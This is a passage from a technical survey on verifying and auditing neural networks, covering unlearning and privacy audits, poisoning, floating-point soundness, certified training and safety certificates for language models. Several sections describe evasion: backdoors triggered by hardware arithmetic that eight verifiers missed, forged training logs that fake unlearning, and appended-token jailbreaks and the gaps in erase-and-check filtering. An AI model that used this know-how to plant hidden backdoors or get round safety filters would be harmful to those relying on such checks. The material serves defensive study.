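To test a claim of unlearning, researchers repeatedly train a network on a random half of some candidate batches, along with other data, and then make it unlearn that half. An auditor examines the resulting network and guesses which batches were in that half. If the auditor guesses right too often, the ε in the unlearning guarantee must be large. The tests gave only very small lower limits on ε for unlearning methods with a mathematical proof. The lower limits often exceeded 50 for methods without one, such as simply training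 further on the remaining data. Since e⁵⁰ is about 5 × 10²¹, a guarantee with such an ε is worthless. The tests can refute a claim of unlearning but can't confirm it, and the auditor has to be able to run the training and unlearning many times.

### Resistance to poisoned data

An attacker poisons training data by adding or altering examples. Whether a particular network contains a backdoor is a property of that network, even if it is hard to determine, but how much an attacker could have achieved by changing a few examples depends on the training procedure. Let A(D) be the network that procedure A produces from data set D. We can say that A resists k changes to D at an input x if A(D′) gives x the same label as A(D) for every data set D′ that differs from D in at most k examples.

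If nobody has tampered with the training data D, a training procedure that always returns the network w and one that returns w only for D produce identical networks. The first resists any number of changes to D, while the second can fail after a single change.

Differential privacy provides some resistance to poisoning. If δ is 0, an attacker who adds k examples can make any outcome at most e^(kε) times as likely, because the definition applies once for each added example. Suppose that training on honest data has a 0.1 percent chance of producing a network that misreads a certain stop sign. With ε = 1, one poisoned example can raise this chance to at most 0.27 percent, and five can raise it to at most 15 percent. With seven, the limit is above 100 percent, so there is no guarantee.

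### What a finished network can reveal

A trained network can reveal information about its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) showed in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that someone with only black-box access can sometimes tell whether a particular record was in the training data. They attacked classifiers trained by commercial services, including one for hospital discharge data, where being in the data set is itself sensitive. Membership inference attacks work because networks often respond differently to examples they were trained on. The strongest attacks train many reference networks, some with the record and some without, and check which group the network under attack resembles.

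Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to run LiRA, a strong attack, on models with up to a billion weights. They measured its success by the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random unused one, which is 0.5 for guessing. LiRA scored 0.699 on a model with 85 million weights but 0.547 on one with 489 million. Training a smaller model twice on half the texts, instead of once on all of them, raised the score from 0.620 to 0.744.

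Weaker attacks, which don't use reference models, often do no better than guessing. An examiner who tried only those might wrongly conclude that the models reveal nothing. LiRA's low scores don't prove privacy either, since a stronger attack might do better.

A membership inference attack, which tries to detect whether a network was trained on a particular item, can appear reliable on one network when it isn't. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) considers someone who wants to prove in court that a developer used their article. They have to show that the attack rarely accuses an innocent developer, which depends on how networks trained without the article would respond to it. We can't learn this from one fixed network. Suppose half of all networks trained without the article have a loss of 0 on it, while their loss on every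 other unused article is 1. If we treat a low loss as proof of use and test this rule on the other unused articles, we find no false accusations, but the rule would wrongly accuse an innocent developer half the time.

A publisher can avoid this problem by adding a random nine-digit number to each article before putting it online. The publisher later compares the probability that the network assigns to that number with the probabilities of all the alternatives. If the developer never used the article, the true number has at most a one in a billion chance of ranking first. The check works on a finished network, but the publisher has to add the number before training. Zhang and colleagues also accept as evidence long passages that the network reproduces word for word, because it is unlikely to produce them by chance.

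### Auditing privacy with one training run

The traditional way to audit differential privacy is to train hundreds of networks, some on each of two data sets that differ by one record, and compare the two groups. Steinke and colleagues found a way to do it with a single training run. The auditor prepares many test examples, called canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether to add it to the training data. After training, the auditor scores each canary, for example by the network's loss on it. The auditor then guesses which canaries were in the training data, and can skip the unclear ones.

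If the procedure is private with δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most

e^ε / (e^ε + 1),

or 73 percent for ε = 1. Suppose the auditor gets 90 of 100 guesses right. By Hoeffding's inequality, we can say with 95 percent confidence that this limit is at least 77.8 percent, so ε is at least 1.25. Even 100 correct guesses would only show that ε is at least 3.5, because a procedure with that ε would have about a 5 percent chance of allowing them all.

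Steinke and colleagues audited a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with DP-SGD, where a proof had shown that ε was at most 4. The audit showed that ε was at least 1.8, which is consistent with the proof. A lower bound above 4 would probably have meant an error in the proof or the program. This auditor could see the weights at every step of training. *UniAud* (2025) reports that single-run audits give much looser bounds when the auditor has only black-box access.

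The coin flips make the audit valid because, without leakage, the auditor can't guess them better than chance. They must happen before training, so someone who receives a finished network can't make them. Even an auditor with black-box access must be able to insert training examples, as *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) explains, so audits of this kind usually require the developer's cooperation.

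A single run can also miss serious violations. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) describes a procedure that publishes its entire data set with probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. This procedure is not private for any ε with δ = 0, but if p is 1 percent, the auditor can expect to get at most 50.5 percent of the guesses right. Another example publishes one randomly chosen record, so the auditor learns nothing about the other canaries. In DP-SGD, the main difficulty is isolating the effect of any one canary, because the effects of many canaries mix in the same weights.

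### Guarantees for a method and for one network

The procedure that sometimes publishes everything also shows why a guarantee for a method may not be enough. If p is one in a million, the procedure satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001, but one run in a million still reveals every record to anyone who receives its result.

Guarantees for training methods usually apply to an average over many runs, or allow a small chance of failure, so someone who buys a network trained with such a method still needs to check it.

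### Certified training and its cost

Certified training makes this check easier by using a verifier's bounds during training. Ideally, training would minimise the worst loss over the perturbation set around each image, but computing this exactly is as hard as verification. Adversarial training uses the loss on an altered image found by an attack, which may be lower than the worst loss. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports that verifiers can't certify the resulting networks in a reasonable time. Early certified training instead minimised an upper bound on this worst loss, which made networks easy to verify but less accurate. Interval propagation works better for this than tighter relaxations do, apparently because its loss changes more smoothly as the weights change.

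Current methods combine attacks and bounds. Suppose an attack finds an image on which the correct class still leads another class by 2 points, while interval propagation can prove only that the lead never falls below −6. One method, CC-IBP, takes a weighted average of the two. If the interval bound has a weight of ¼, the average is

¾ × 2 + ¼ × (−6) = 0,

and training adjusts the weights to increase it. This pushes the network towards tighter bounds without relying entirely on the pessimistic value of −6. But the average is not a valid bound on the true lead, so good results during training prove nothing. A verifier still has to check the finished network, usually with branch and bound.

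These networks are easier to verify, but they make more mistakes on unaltered images. The small CIFAR-10 network mentioned earlier had certified training and classifies only about 45 percent of unaltered images correctly. The ordinary network gets about 95 percent right, but it is also larger, so certified training doesn't account for the whole gap. Adversarial training reduces accuracy by much less, about 8 percentage points on average.

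The small certified network is several years old, but De Palma still describes the loss of accuracy as significant. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares recent methods and sets minimum accuracies that a network must reach to be considered. For changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the minimums are 40 percent accuracy on unaltered images and 25 percent certified accuracy. For changes of up to 2/255, they are 60 and 40 percent. The best networks exceed these minimums, but a comparison of ordinary classifiers would be unlikely to set a minimum as low as 40 percent on unaltered images.

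Researchers are trying to reduce this drawback by having the network learn from an adversarially trained "teacher". Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, train the network to match the teacher's output probabilities. They report up to 5.40 percentage points more certified accuracy than when it matches the teacher's internal features, as in De Palma's method. Such gains may partly reflect better tuning, since *CTBENCH* (2024) found that the advantage of newer methods shrank considerably when older ones were tuned just as carefully.

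### Proving how someone trained a network

If a property belongs to the training procedure, an outsider needs evidence about the training run. One form of evidence is a proof of learning, a log in which the developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the batches and settings used in between. A checker can then repeat any part of the run and compare the results, allowing for small differences in how computers round numbers. Repeating the whole run takes about as much computation as the original training, but the checker can repeat only a sample of the steps.

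Thudi and colleagues point out that these logs were meant to expose thieves, who have only the final network and would have to invent an entire training run. A company that falsely claims to have unlearned some data already has a genuine log. It can keep all the saved weights and replace only the batches that contained that data. Whether a checker notices depends on how closely the forged steps reproduce the saved weights and how much difference the checker allows.

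The bank could demand that the firm's cryptographic proof also be zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals neither the data nor the weights. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to unlearning and proposes defences against two known forging methods. The extra computation that Goldwasser and colleagues warn of is a heavy burden for large networks, which already take a great deal of computation to train.

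Even a perfect proof of training covers only the stated program and data. If a copy of a deleted record remains in the data under another name, the proof will still be valid. The proof also does not show that the procedure is private, which requires a separate mathematical argument.

The developer can also choose among several runs. Suppose a hospital runs a private training procedure a thousand times and publishes the network that makes the best prediction for one patient, with a valid proof for that run. Each run was private, but the hospital used the patient's record to choose among them, so the privacy guarantee for a single run doesn't cover the published network. To prevent this, the hospital would have to commit to one run in advance, with random numbers that it can't choose or replace.

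## Does a proof about the model hold for the system that runs it?

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, but the computer that runs it keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after almost every step. The computer may also run a converted or compressed copy of the network, and the inputs come from a camera or a form. A proof about the fixed model applies to the deployed network only if the property still holds despite all these differences.

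### Rounding and the order of additions

Most networks use floating-point numbers, which consist of a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. The common 32-bit format, single precision, keeps 24 significant binary digits, and the 64-bit format, double precision, keeps 53.

In single precision, the next number after 2²⁴ (16,777,216) is 2²⁴ + 2. The computer therefore rounds 2²⁴ + 1 back to 2²⁴, and

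2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0.

The same sum correctly gives 1 in double precision. Single precision also gives 1 if the computer subtracts first, as in 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1. The order of additions can change the result in floating-point arithmetic, unlike in arithmetic on real numbers.

A unit in a network may add up thousands of products, and a graphics processor splits this work across many parallel threads. The order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. Cordeiro and colleagues add that some software chooses between algorithms for the same layer while it is running, or merges neighbouring layers to save time. The deployed network may therefore give different outputs for the same input, which the fixed model never does.

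The differences are usually tiny, so they matter only when a decision is very close. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained robust classifiers for handwritten digits and small photographs and checked them with MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier described earlier. They then looked for images around which the network was only just robust, so that rounding could change the decision. They tested five ways of computing the same convolutional layers in PyTorch. For each one, they found images that the network misclassified although MIPVerify had reported that no such image existed within the permitted change.

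In another test, changing a single pixel by at most a millionth switched no ReLU on or off, so the scores should have changed smoothly, but they fluctuated irregularly because of accumulated rounding errors. These errors differed across the five implementations, so each needed its own misclassified images. MIPVerify's solver also rounds, so the verifier may have contributed to some of the disagreements.

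Whether a proof still holds after rounding depends on its margin. If a verifier proves that the correct class always leads by at least 0.01, and rounding can change the lead by at most 0.001, the correct class still leads in the deployed network. If the verifier reports only that the property holds, the user can't tell how large the margin is.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verifier described as "sound" may not guarantee anything about the deployed network, because the word is used in two ways. *No Soundness in the Real World* distinguishes them. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact output of the mathematical model, despite the verifier's own rounding. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed network can produce, given the network's number format, hardware and possible orders of addition.

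Interval propagation can achieve theoretical soundness by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. This doesn't guarantee practical soundness, because the deployed network may add numbers in a different order and return a value outside the verifier's range. An example is the sum of 1, 1 and 2²⁴ in single precision. If the verifier adds the two ones first, it gets 2 and then 2²⁴ + 2. Both are exact, so its range contains only 2²⁴ + 2. If the deployed network starts with 2²⁴, it loses each 1 to rounding and returns 2²⁴. For a sum of constants, CROWN and DeepPoly reduce to interval propagation and fail in the same way. Verifiers that use zonotopes widen their ranges slightly, but the result of a longer sum can still fall outside them.

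The same paper also shows that interval propagation is practically sound if it uses the same number format and the same order of additions as the deployed network. If the order can vary, a verifier could follow the orders that give the lowest and highest results, but those orders are hard to find. Simple rules such as "largest numbers first" don't always work, and the researchers suspect that the problem is NP-hard.

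To test existing tools, researchers took a digit classifier with an accuracy of 98.11 percent and added small components that respond to the number format or the order of additions. These components act like backdoors triggered by the computer instead of the input. When PyTorch ran one modified network on a graphics processor, its accuracy was still 98.11 percent with batches of ten images, but only 0.11 percent with one image at a time.

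The researchers ran eight verifiers, including MIPVerify, DeepPoly and two tools based on CROWN. None detected a backdoor that activated when the deployed network used a different precision from the verifier. All eight detected the easiest of three backdoors based on the order of additions but missed the hardest. The hardest never activated in any of the eight computing environments tested, so it shows only what could happen. The precision backdoor is stronger evidence because it did activate.

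Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such components, so the experiment mainly concerns dishonest suppliers, like the firm the bank hired. But the paper also cites work from 2025 in which changing the order of additions was enough to create adversarial inputs for ordinary networks.

Rounding can also invalidate a counterexample when it is run on a different machine, which is why the 2025 verification competition scored the tools under two rules. Kaulen and colleagues say they had not noticed such differences between machines in earlier years, and suggest research into counterexamples that work on all hardware. Anyone who receives a counterexample should run it on the machine that will run the network. If it fails there, the network may still be unsafe, because a slightly different input may break the property.

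### Conversion, compression and preprocessing

Cordeiro and colleagues describe the conversion of networks to ONNX files for verifiers as largely manual and unverified, and nothing converts the verified file back into the original program. A proof about the file therefore applies to the original only if the conversion was correct. This is hard to check because the ONNX documentation describes convolution, the main operation in many image networks, in a single sentence without a formula, and refers to other software's documentation for some other operations. ONNX also doesn't specify the order of additions. A working group has started on a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

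Sometimes people change a network so that verifiers can handle it. One group of competition benchmarks comes from database software in which a first network's prediction determines which of several other networks runs next. Verifiers don't support this switch well, so the benchmark's developers trained one larger network to replace all of them. Proving a property of the replacement doesn't guarantee that the original system has it.

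Companies also compress networks after training. Quantisation replaces the weights with numbers from a short list, often 8-bit integers, which saves memory and time. Suppose a classifier accepts an input if the score 0.504x₁ − 0.496x₂ is above 0. It accepts the input (1, 1), where the score is 0.008. If quantisation rounds 0.504 and 0.496 to the nearest hundredth, both become 0.50, the score becomes 0, and the classifier no longer accepts the input. A proof about the original weights doesn't cover the quantised network, so someone has to verify that network separately or prove that the two are close enough for the original result to carry over.

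Preprocessing can make a correct proof irrelevant. Suppose a verifier proves that a network is robust for pixel values between 0 and 1, but the camera software delivers values from 0 to 255 and nobody rescales them. The proof then covers almost none of the real pictures. Less obvious differences matter too. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work in which accuracy differed by 6 percent once the researchers took account of every step from camera to network, such as sensor noise and the software that processes the pictures.

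Converting real-world data to numbers can also cause false alarms. If a form has a yes-or-no question, the network may receive 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". Restricting the verifier to these two values creates separate cases, and checking them quickly takes too long when there are many such questions. People therefore often allow the whole range from 0 to 1. The verifier may then report a counterexample in which the answer is 0.97, which no applicant can give.

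### Can verification include the arithmetic?

One remedy is to use simpler arithmetic, such as fixed-point. Fixed-point numbers have a fixed number of digits after the point, so a computer can treat them as scaled integers. Adding integers gives the same result in any order, as long as no sum is too large for the format. *No Soundness in the Real World* suggests fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to practically sound verification, because the rounding error has a known limit. Jia and Rinard also recommend quantised networks. The verifier must then handle integers and their rounding, which requires different methods from those in mainstream tools, and must model exactly the integer operations that the device performs.

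A second remedy is to keep floating-point numbers and allow for the worst rounding error. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the error of a sum of n products a₁, …, aₙ to about

n × u × (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|),

where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. The limit holds for every order of additions, so the verifier doesn't have to find the worst one. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, it is about 6, which covers both possible answers, 0 and 1. For a unit that adds 784 products, none larger than 0.1 in size, it is about 0.004.

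This makes practical soundness look more achievable than the suspected NP-hardness of finding the exact extremes suggests. But the limit is pessimistic, and later layers can magnify the error, so a verifier that uses this limit will return "unknown" more often. The limit also doesn't cover algorithms that do more than reorder the sum. Jia and Rinard point to Winograd convolution, which runs faster but has larger rounding errors, and say that researchers have yet to study how effective sound methods would be if extended to it. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) studies the rounding problem for certificates that limit how much a network can magnify a change.

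One can also fix the computing environment and verify the network only for that environment. This suits an aircraft computer that runs one version of the software for years much better than a cloud service, which may move a network between different processors or change the batch size with demand.

The most direct approach is to verify the code that runs the network, using tools made for ordinary software. This requires the source code of every library involved. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, existing software verifiers struggle with the size and complexity of neural network code, and automated testing currently works better but can't prove correctness.

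### Who checks the verifier?

A verifier is a complicated program and can be wrong even about the mathematical model. Jia and Rinard note that others had seen Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally give incorrect results on large benchmarks. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network that exploits rounding errors in the general-purpose solvers inside some verifiers. In their tests, MIPVerify and two other tools gave wrong results on this network, while DeepPoly, DeepZ and the two tools based on CROWN detected the problem.

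Two of the competition's benchmarks help find such errors by using problems with known answers. The first, SoundnessBench, contains networks with deliberately planted counterexamples that ordinary gradient attacks have trouble finding. Every property in it is false, so a verifier that returns "holds" probably has a bug.

The other, SAT ReLU, turns logical formulas into networks, much like the construction used earlier to explain NP-completeness. It contains 50 formulas that can be made true and 50 that can't, with up to 100 variables each, so it can reveal both false proofs and false reports of a violation.

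As of 2025, the organisers had not yet used these known answers in scoring, so a false "holds" could still earn points. They planned to explore using them. Passing these tests also doesn't prove that a verifier is correct, for the same reason that testing a network doesn't prove the network is correct.

A verifier can avoid the need for trust by supplying a proof that a much simpler program can check. For a violation, the counterexample is enough. For "holds", the proof has to rule out a counterexample in every case. Take the two-neuron network again, where y should always be above 0. When both neurons are on, y = 3 − 2x₁, so 2x₁ + y = 3. A counterexample would need y ≤ 0, and the input limits require x₁ ≤ 1. Doubling the second inequality and adding the first gives

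2x₁ + y ≤ 2.

Since 2x₁ + y is 3, this would mean 3 ≤ 2, which is impossible. The verifier records which inequalities to add and how many times. The checker repeats the addition for each case and confirms that the cases cover every possibility. Most of the verifier's complicated code is for choosing the splits and finding the right multiples, and the checker doesn't need that code.

The verifier Marabou produces proofs of this kind. Its built-in checker uses floating-point numbers, so rounding could affect the check too. Researchers have written another checker in Imandra, a language suited to formal proofs, which calculates exactly but runs more slowly. Proofs can also become very long, since each final case needs its own contradiction. Kaulen and colleagues list requiring proofs for "holds" answers as a long-term goal for the competition. Even an exact checker confirms the property only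 for the model as specified, so the arithmetic of the deployed network still has to be analysed separately.

### From vectors to aircraft, roads and people

The safety of a network's output vector matters because of its effect on the larger system. Cordeiro and colleagues divide the argument from the network to that system into three proofs. A simple robot can illustrate them. The robot drives towards a wall from up to 100 metres away. Once a second, software divides the distance d by 100 and gives the result z to a network. The network returns a number a, and the software sets the speed to 100a metres per second.

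1. The network has the required property: for every z between 0 and 1, a lies between 0 and z/2.
2. Any network with this property gives a safe speed once the software has converted the units: the speed lies between 0 and d/2.
3. Any controller that chooses such speeds keeps the robot away from the wall: in one second it covers at most half the remaining distance.

After each second, the robot is still between 0 and 100 metres from the wall, so the same argument applies again. Only the first proof depends on the weights, so if engineers retrain the network, they have to repeat that proof but can keep the other two.

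The third proof assumes that the sensor is accurate and that the motor runs at the commanded speed. If the sensor can read one metre too high, a robot half a metre from the wall may measure 1.5 metres, set its speed to 0.75 metres per second and crash, even though the network has the property that the verifier proved.

Most machines move in more complicated ways, so programs for closed-loop verification analyze the network and the machine together. They start with a set of possible states, such as positions and speeds, and bound the network's outputs over this set. They then use equations of motion to bound the states at the next step, and repeat. Each step overestimates the set of possible states a little, and these errors can build up until the bounds are too loose to be useful.

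Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the results of a friendly competition between four such tools. One problem involved VerticalCAS, a set of nine small networks that advise a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend. At the start, another aircraft is about 130 feet below and the pilot is descending towards it. The vertical distance has to stay above 100 feet at each of the next ten one-second steps. An advisory usually leaves the pilot some choice of acceleration, so the tools considered a pilot who always chooses the middle value and one who always chooses the value that brings the aircraft closer together:

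| Initial rate of descent | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | Verified | Verified |
| 22.5 feet per second | Verified | Violated |
| 25.5 feet per second | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 feet per second | Violated | Violated |

Three tools gave the same results in the middle column, and the two that tested the worst acceleration gave the same results in the last. At 22.5 feet per second, whether the same networks are safe depends on the acceleration the pilot chooses. Neither strategy covers every sequence of choices a pilot could make. A violation also doesn't mean a near-collision, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally when the ten seconds end.

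Whether a system meets its specification can depend on the controller's timing as well as on the network. In a pendulum-balancing problem, three tools proved that a network met its specification when it updated the force every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool modeled the updates as continuous, and in its analysis the pendulum entered the safe range too late.

These proofs cover only a limited time, but a proof that the system can never leave a safe set of states, like the one for the robot, has no time limit. One benchmark in the 2025 network verification competition requires proofs of the second kind for nine control tasks, with the equations of motion built into the network file so that ordinary verifiers can read them. Such proofs are only as accurate as the equations. Another benchmark replaces a drone's equations of motion with a small trained network, so a proof applies to that approximation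 and may not apply to the drone.

A bank's customers, unlike a physical system, can't be modelled with equations of motion. A fairness proof may establish that a network gives the same decision to two applications that differ only in sex. The bank can still treat the two applicants unequally if staff can overrule the network, or if they record part-time income differently for women and men. To rule this out, someone has to examine how the bank fills in the forms and what it does with the network's answers.

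## What can be established about a large language model?

The proofs described so far concern networks that take a fixed list of numbers and return a few scores. A large language model takes a text of any length and returns a probability for each token that could come next. To write a reply, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The model is still a fixed function, but the same prompt can get a different reply each time. The useful claims are about how likely harmful replies are, because almost every possible text has some tiny probability, and a claim like "this prompt never gets a harmful reply" is therefore nearly always false.

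Text also differs from images in that a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount, and a small edit such as adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. A robustness specification for text can instead list permitted word replacements. If ten words in a sentence each have five synonyms, the sentence has 6¹⁰ versions, or about 60 million, and someone has to make sure that they all mean the same thing. A prompt can be thousands of words long and have far more versions.

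It is harder to say what a good output is, too. A program can check exactly whether a reply contains a certain email address, but "harmful" and "biased" require a judgement, usually from people or another model. The judge's errors then become part of the result. Suppose a share b of the replies is harmful, and the judge flags a share d of the harmful replies and, wrongly, a share e of the harmless ones. The share it flags is

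r = db + e(1 − b).

If b is 2 percent, d is 0.7 and e is 0.05, then r is 6.3 percent. A certificate can establish the 6.3 percent very precisely, even though the true share is 2 percent.

### Verified classifiers for sentences

One way to apply ordinary verifiers to text is to convert each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that similar sentences get similar lists. A small classifier then takes the embeddings as input, and the verifier analyses only the classifier.

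The safeNLP benchmark in the 2025 verification competition does this for two tasks. European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human, so one classifier has to recognise the question "are you a robot?" however the user words it. The other classifier deals with medical questions. Kaulen and colleagues report that each embedding has 30 numbers, and each classifier has 128 hidden ReLU units and about 4,000 weights. The benchmark's developers took sentences that the classifier should recognise and generated variants of each, with typing errors, changed words or a complete rephrasing. They then drew the smallest box around the embeddings of these variants. The classifier has to label every point in the box correctly. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, reached a definite answer for all 1,080 boxes, with a limit of 20 seconds each. It proved that the classifier meets this requirement in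 433 boxes and found a wrongly labelled point in each of the other 647.

These results are about points in a box, and most of the points don't correspond to any sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this the embedding gap. Because of it, a counterexample may be a list of numbers that no text produces, and a proof may cover very few real sentences apart from those used to draw the box. Casadio and colleagues found that small regions are easier to verify but contain fewer new sentences. Regions drawn around rephrased sentences were easier to verify and contained more new sentences than regions of a fixed shape around a single sentence.

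A box can also contain embeddings of sentences that should get a different label. A language model rephrased one of the original sentences, "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If the box contains both embeddings, proving that the classifier gives every point in it the same label also proves that the classifier mislabels the rephrased sentence.

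### Why attention is hard to bound

To verify a language model itself, a verifier has to handle attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens in a transformer, the usual design for language models. Attention computes a score sᵢ for each token, turns the scores into shares, and returns a weighted average of the tokens' values vᵢ:

aᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ)),  output = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ.

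In the layers described earlier, the weights are fixed and only the values vary with the input. Here the shares also vary with the input, so the verifier has to bound products of two uncertain numbers. Splitting the problem into cases makes a ReLU exactly linear in each case, but the exponentials remain curved.

Suppose two tokens both have a value of 1, and each token's share of the attention lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The output is always 1 because the shares add up to 1. Interval propagation bounds each share separately, so it puts the output between 0.4 and 1.6. This unnecessary uncertainty carries into the scores of the next attention layer, where the exponentials can magnify it.

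The competition included two small image transformers, with 68,000 to 76,000 weights and two or three layers. Their developers had kept them small and replaced one kind of normalisation to make them easier to verify. For changes of up to 1/255 per colour value, the best tool proved robustness for 125 of 200 images within 100 seconds each. These were the harder cases, because the developers had removed images that were easy to prove or had known counterexamples. In the same competition, the tool settled all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million weights, though some allowed only one pixel to change. So the number of weights is not the only obstacle, but language models have both billions of weights and many layers of attention.

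### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

A proof can be much shorter if someone understands how the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention layer and about 8,300 weights, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are only 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, so they could run each network on all of them. The average accuracy was 99.92 percent.

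They then examined the weights and found that the networks give more attention to larger numbers. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so 12 gets about twelve times as much attention as 10. The networks then copy the highest-attention numbers to their output.

Because attention computes a weighted average, a proof doesn't need to check every list. For the list 50, 7, 21, 30, it is enough to check simpler lists that have the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other number, such as 50, 7, 7, 30 and 50, 21, 21, 30. If the network gets all the simpler lists right, it also gets the original right. This proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input. It establishes an accuracy of at least 95.3 percent on average, which is between four and five points lower than the accuracy found by running every input.

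Gross and colleagues also tried much shorter proofs that rely more heavily on the explanation. These proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of each number, and assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. One of the best used about a sixteenth as much computation as the 95.3 percent proof, but established only 70 percent accuracy. Without a trick for combining two sources of error, the same proof established 35 percent, and some other versions established almost nothing.

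The unexplained parts of these networks are small, but a proof has to assume they combine in the most harmful way. The resulting error bound grows with each matrix multiplication, as the bound for AlexNet grew with each layer. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why these errors stay small in practice. They suggest replacing the worst-case assumption with an estimate of typical behaviour, but the result would no longer be a proof. The problem is likely to be worse in a large language model, which has many more layers and no comparably complete explanation.

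The method may be more useful for testing explanations of a network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how to score an explanation by the proof it makes possible, since a more accurate explanation should lead to a tighter bound or a shorter proof. The score could show that a convincing-sounding explanation leaves out much of what the network does.

### Filters and restricted output

Developers can put simpler safeguards around a language model instead of analysing it. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, consider attackers who add tokens to a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. Their method, erase-and-check, removes tokens from the prompt and runs a safety filter on the original and each shortened version. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

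Suppose the filter flags a harmful request, and an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end. One of the shortened versions is then the original request, which the filter flags, so the method always blocks the prompt. This proof does not require bounds on any network's outputs.

The method needs 21 checks if attackers can add tokens only at the end, but it has to try every way of removing tokens if attackers can add them anywhere. There are 166,751 ways to remove up to three tokens from a 100-token prompt, and more than 10²⁰ ways to remove exactly 20. Extra checks also increase the risk of blocking harmless prompts. If the filter wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless texts, 21 checks could block up to 21 percent of harmless prompts.

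The certificate covers only added tokens, so an attacker who rephrases the request may still get past the filter. It also does not cover requests that the filter misses in their original form. It establishes nothing about the language model itself, which might answer every harmful request without the filter.

Constrained decoding restricts the output instead. As *ChopChop* (2025) explains, while the model generates text, a program checks whether the text so far can still be completed to satisfy a rule, and blocks tokens that would make this impossible. If the final check is correct, every text it returns satisfies the rule, even if the model has random weights. This works well for rules with exact definitions, such as the grammar of a programming language. It can't guarantee harmless text, because nobody has an exact check for harmlessness.

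### Statistical certificates of bias

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a certificate that gives upper and lower limits, at a stated confidence level, on the probability that a model's own replies are unbiased. It covers replies to sets of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, with a randomly chosen prefix added. The prefix may be a string of random tokens, a mixture of known jailbreaks (texts written by people to get around safety training), or a slightly altered jailbreak.

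*Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains the choice to certify a probability. People use these models for so many purposes that some prompts will always get a biased reply, so trying to prove that none do is pointless. Randomised smoothing would not help either, because it certifies a smoothed model that takes far too much computation to use.

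These certificates use the same kind of reasoning as other random tests. If an examiner tries 200 random prefixes and the judge finds biased replies for 30 of them, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true probability of a biased reply between about 5 and 25 percent, with 95 percent confidence. An attacker who searches for the worst prefix may still succeed every time.

*Compared to What?* (2026) points out that tests comparing prompts that differ only in a demographic group tacitly attribute any difference between the replies to that group. But replies can also differ because the program draws tokens at random, or because any change of wording affects the model. Suppose the replies differ in 15 percent of cases when a woman's name replaces a man's. If they also differ in 14 percent of cases when one man's name replaces another's, sex explains very little of the difference. These other causes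 matter most if the judge counts every difference as bias, and less if it looks for stereotypes in the replies.

### Certain bounds on the probability of a bad reply

A certificate based on random samples always has some chance of being wrong. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute limits without this uncertainty by adding up the probabilities of particular replies. They analyse the model without filters because anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove the filters. The probability of a reply made of tokens t₁, …, tₙ to a prompt p is

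P(t₁ | p) × P(t₂ | p, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | p, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

BEAVER explores the possible replies as a tree, always continuing with the most probable unfinished one. A fixed program checks each finished reply.

For example, suppose the prompt asks for a private email address, and the model's first token is "Sorry" with probability 0.6, "Her" with probability 0.3 and something else with probability 0.1. BEAVER continues with "Sorry" and finds that the reply ends there with probability 0.9, so this harmless reply has probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. It then continues with "Her". Suppose the next token is the address with probability 0.8 and, for simplicity, that the address completes the reply. This leak has probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. After running the model three times, BEAVER has established that the probability of a harmless reply is at least 0.54 and at most 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. The remaining 0.22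 belongs to replies that it hasn't explored.

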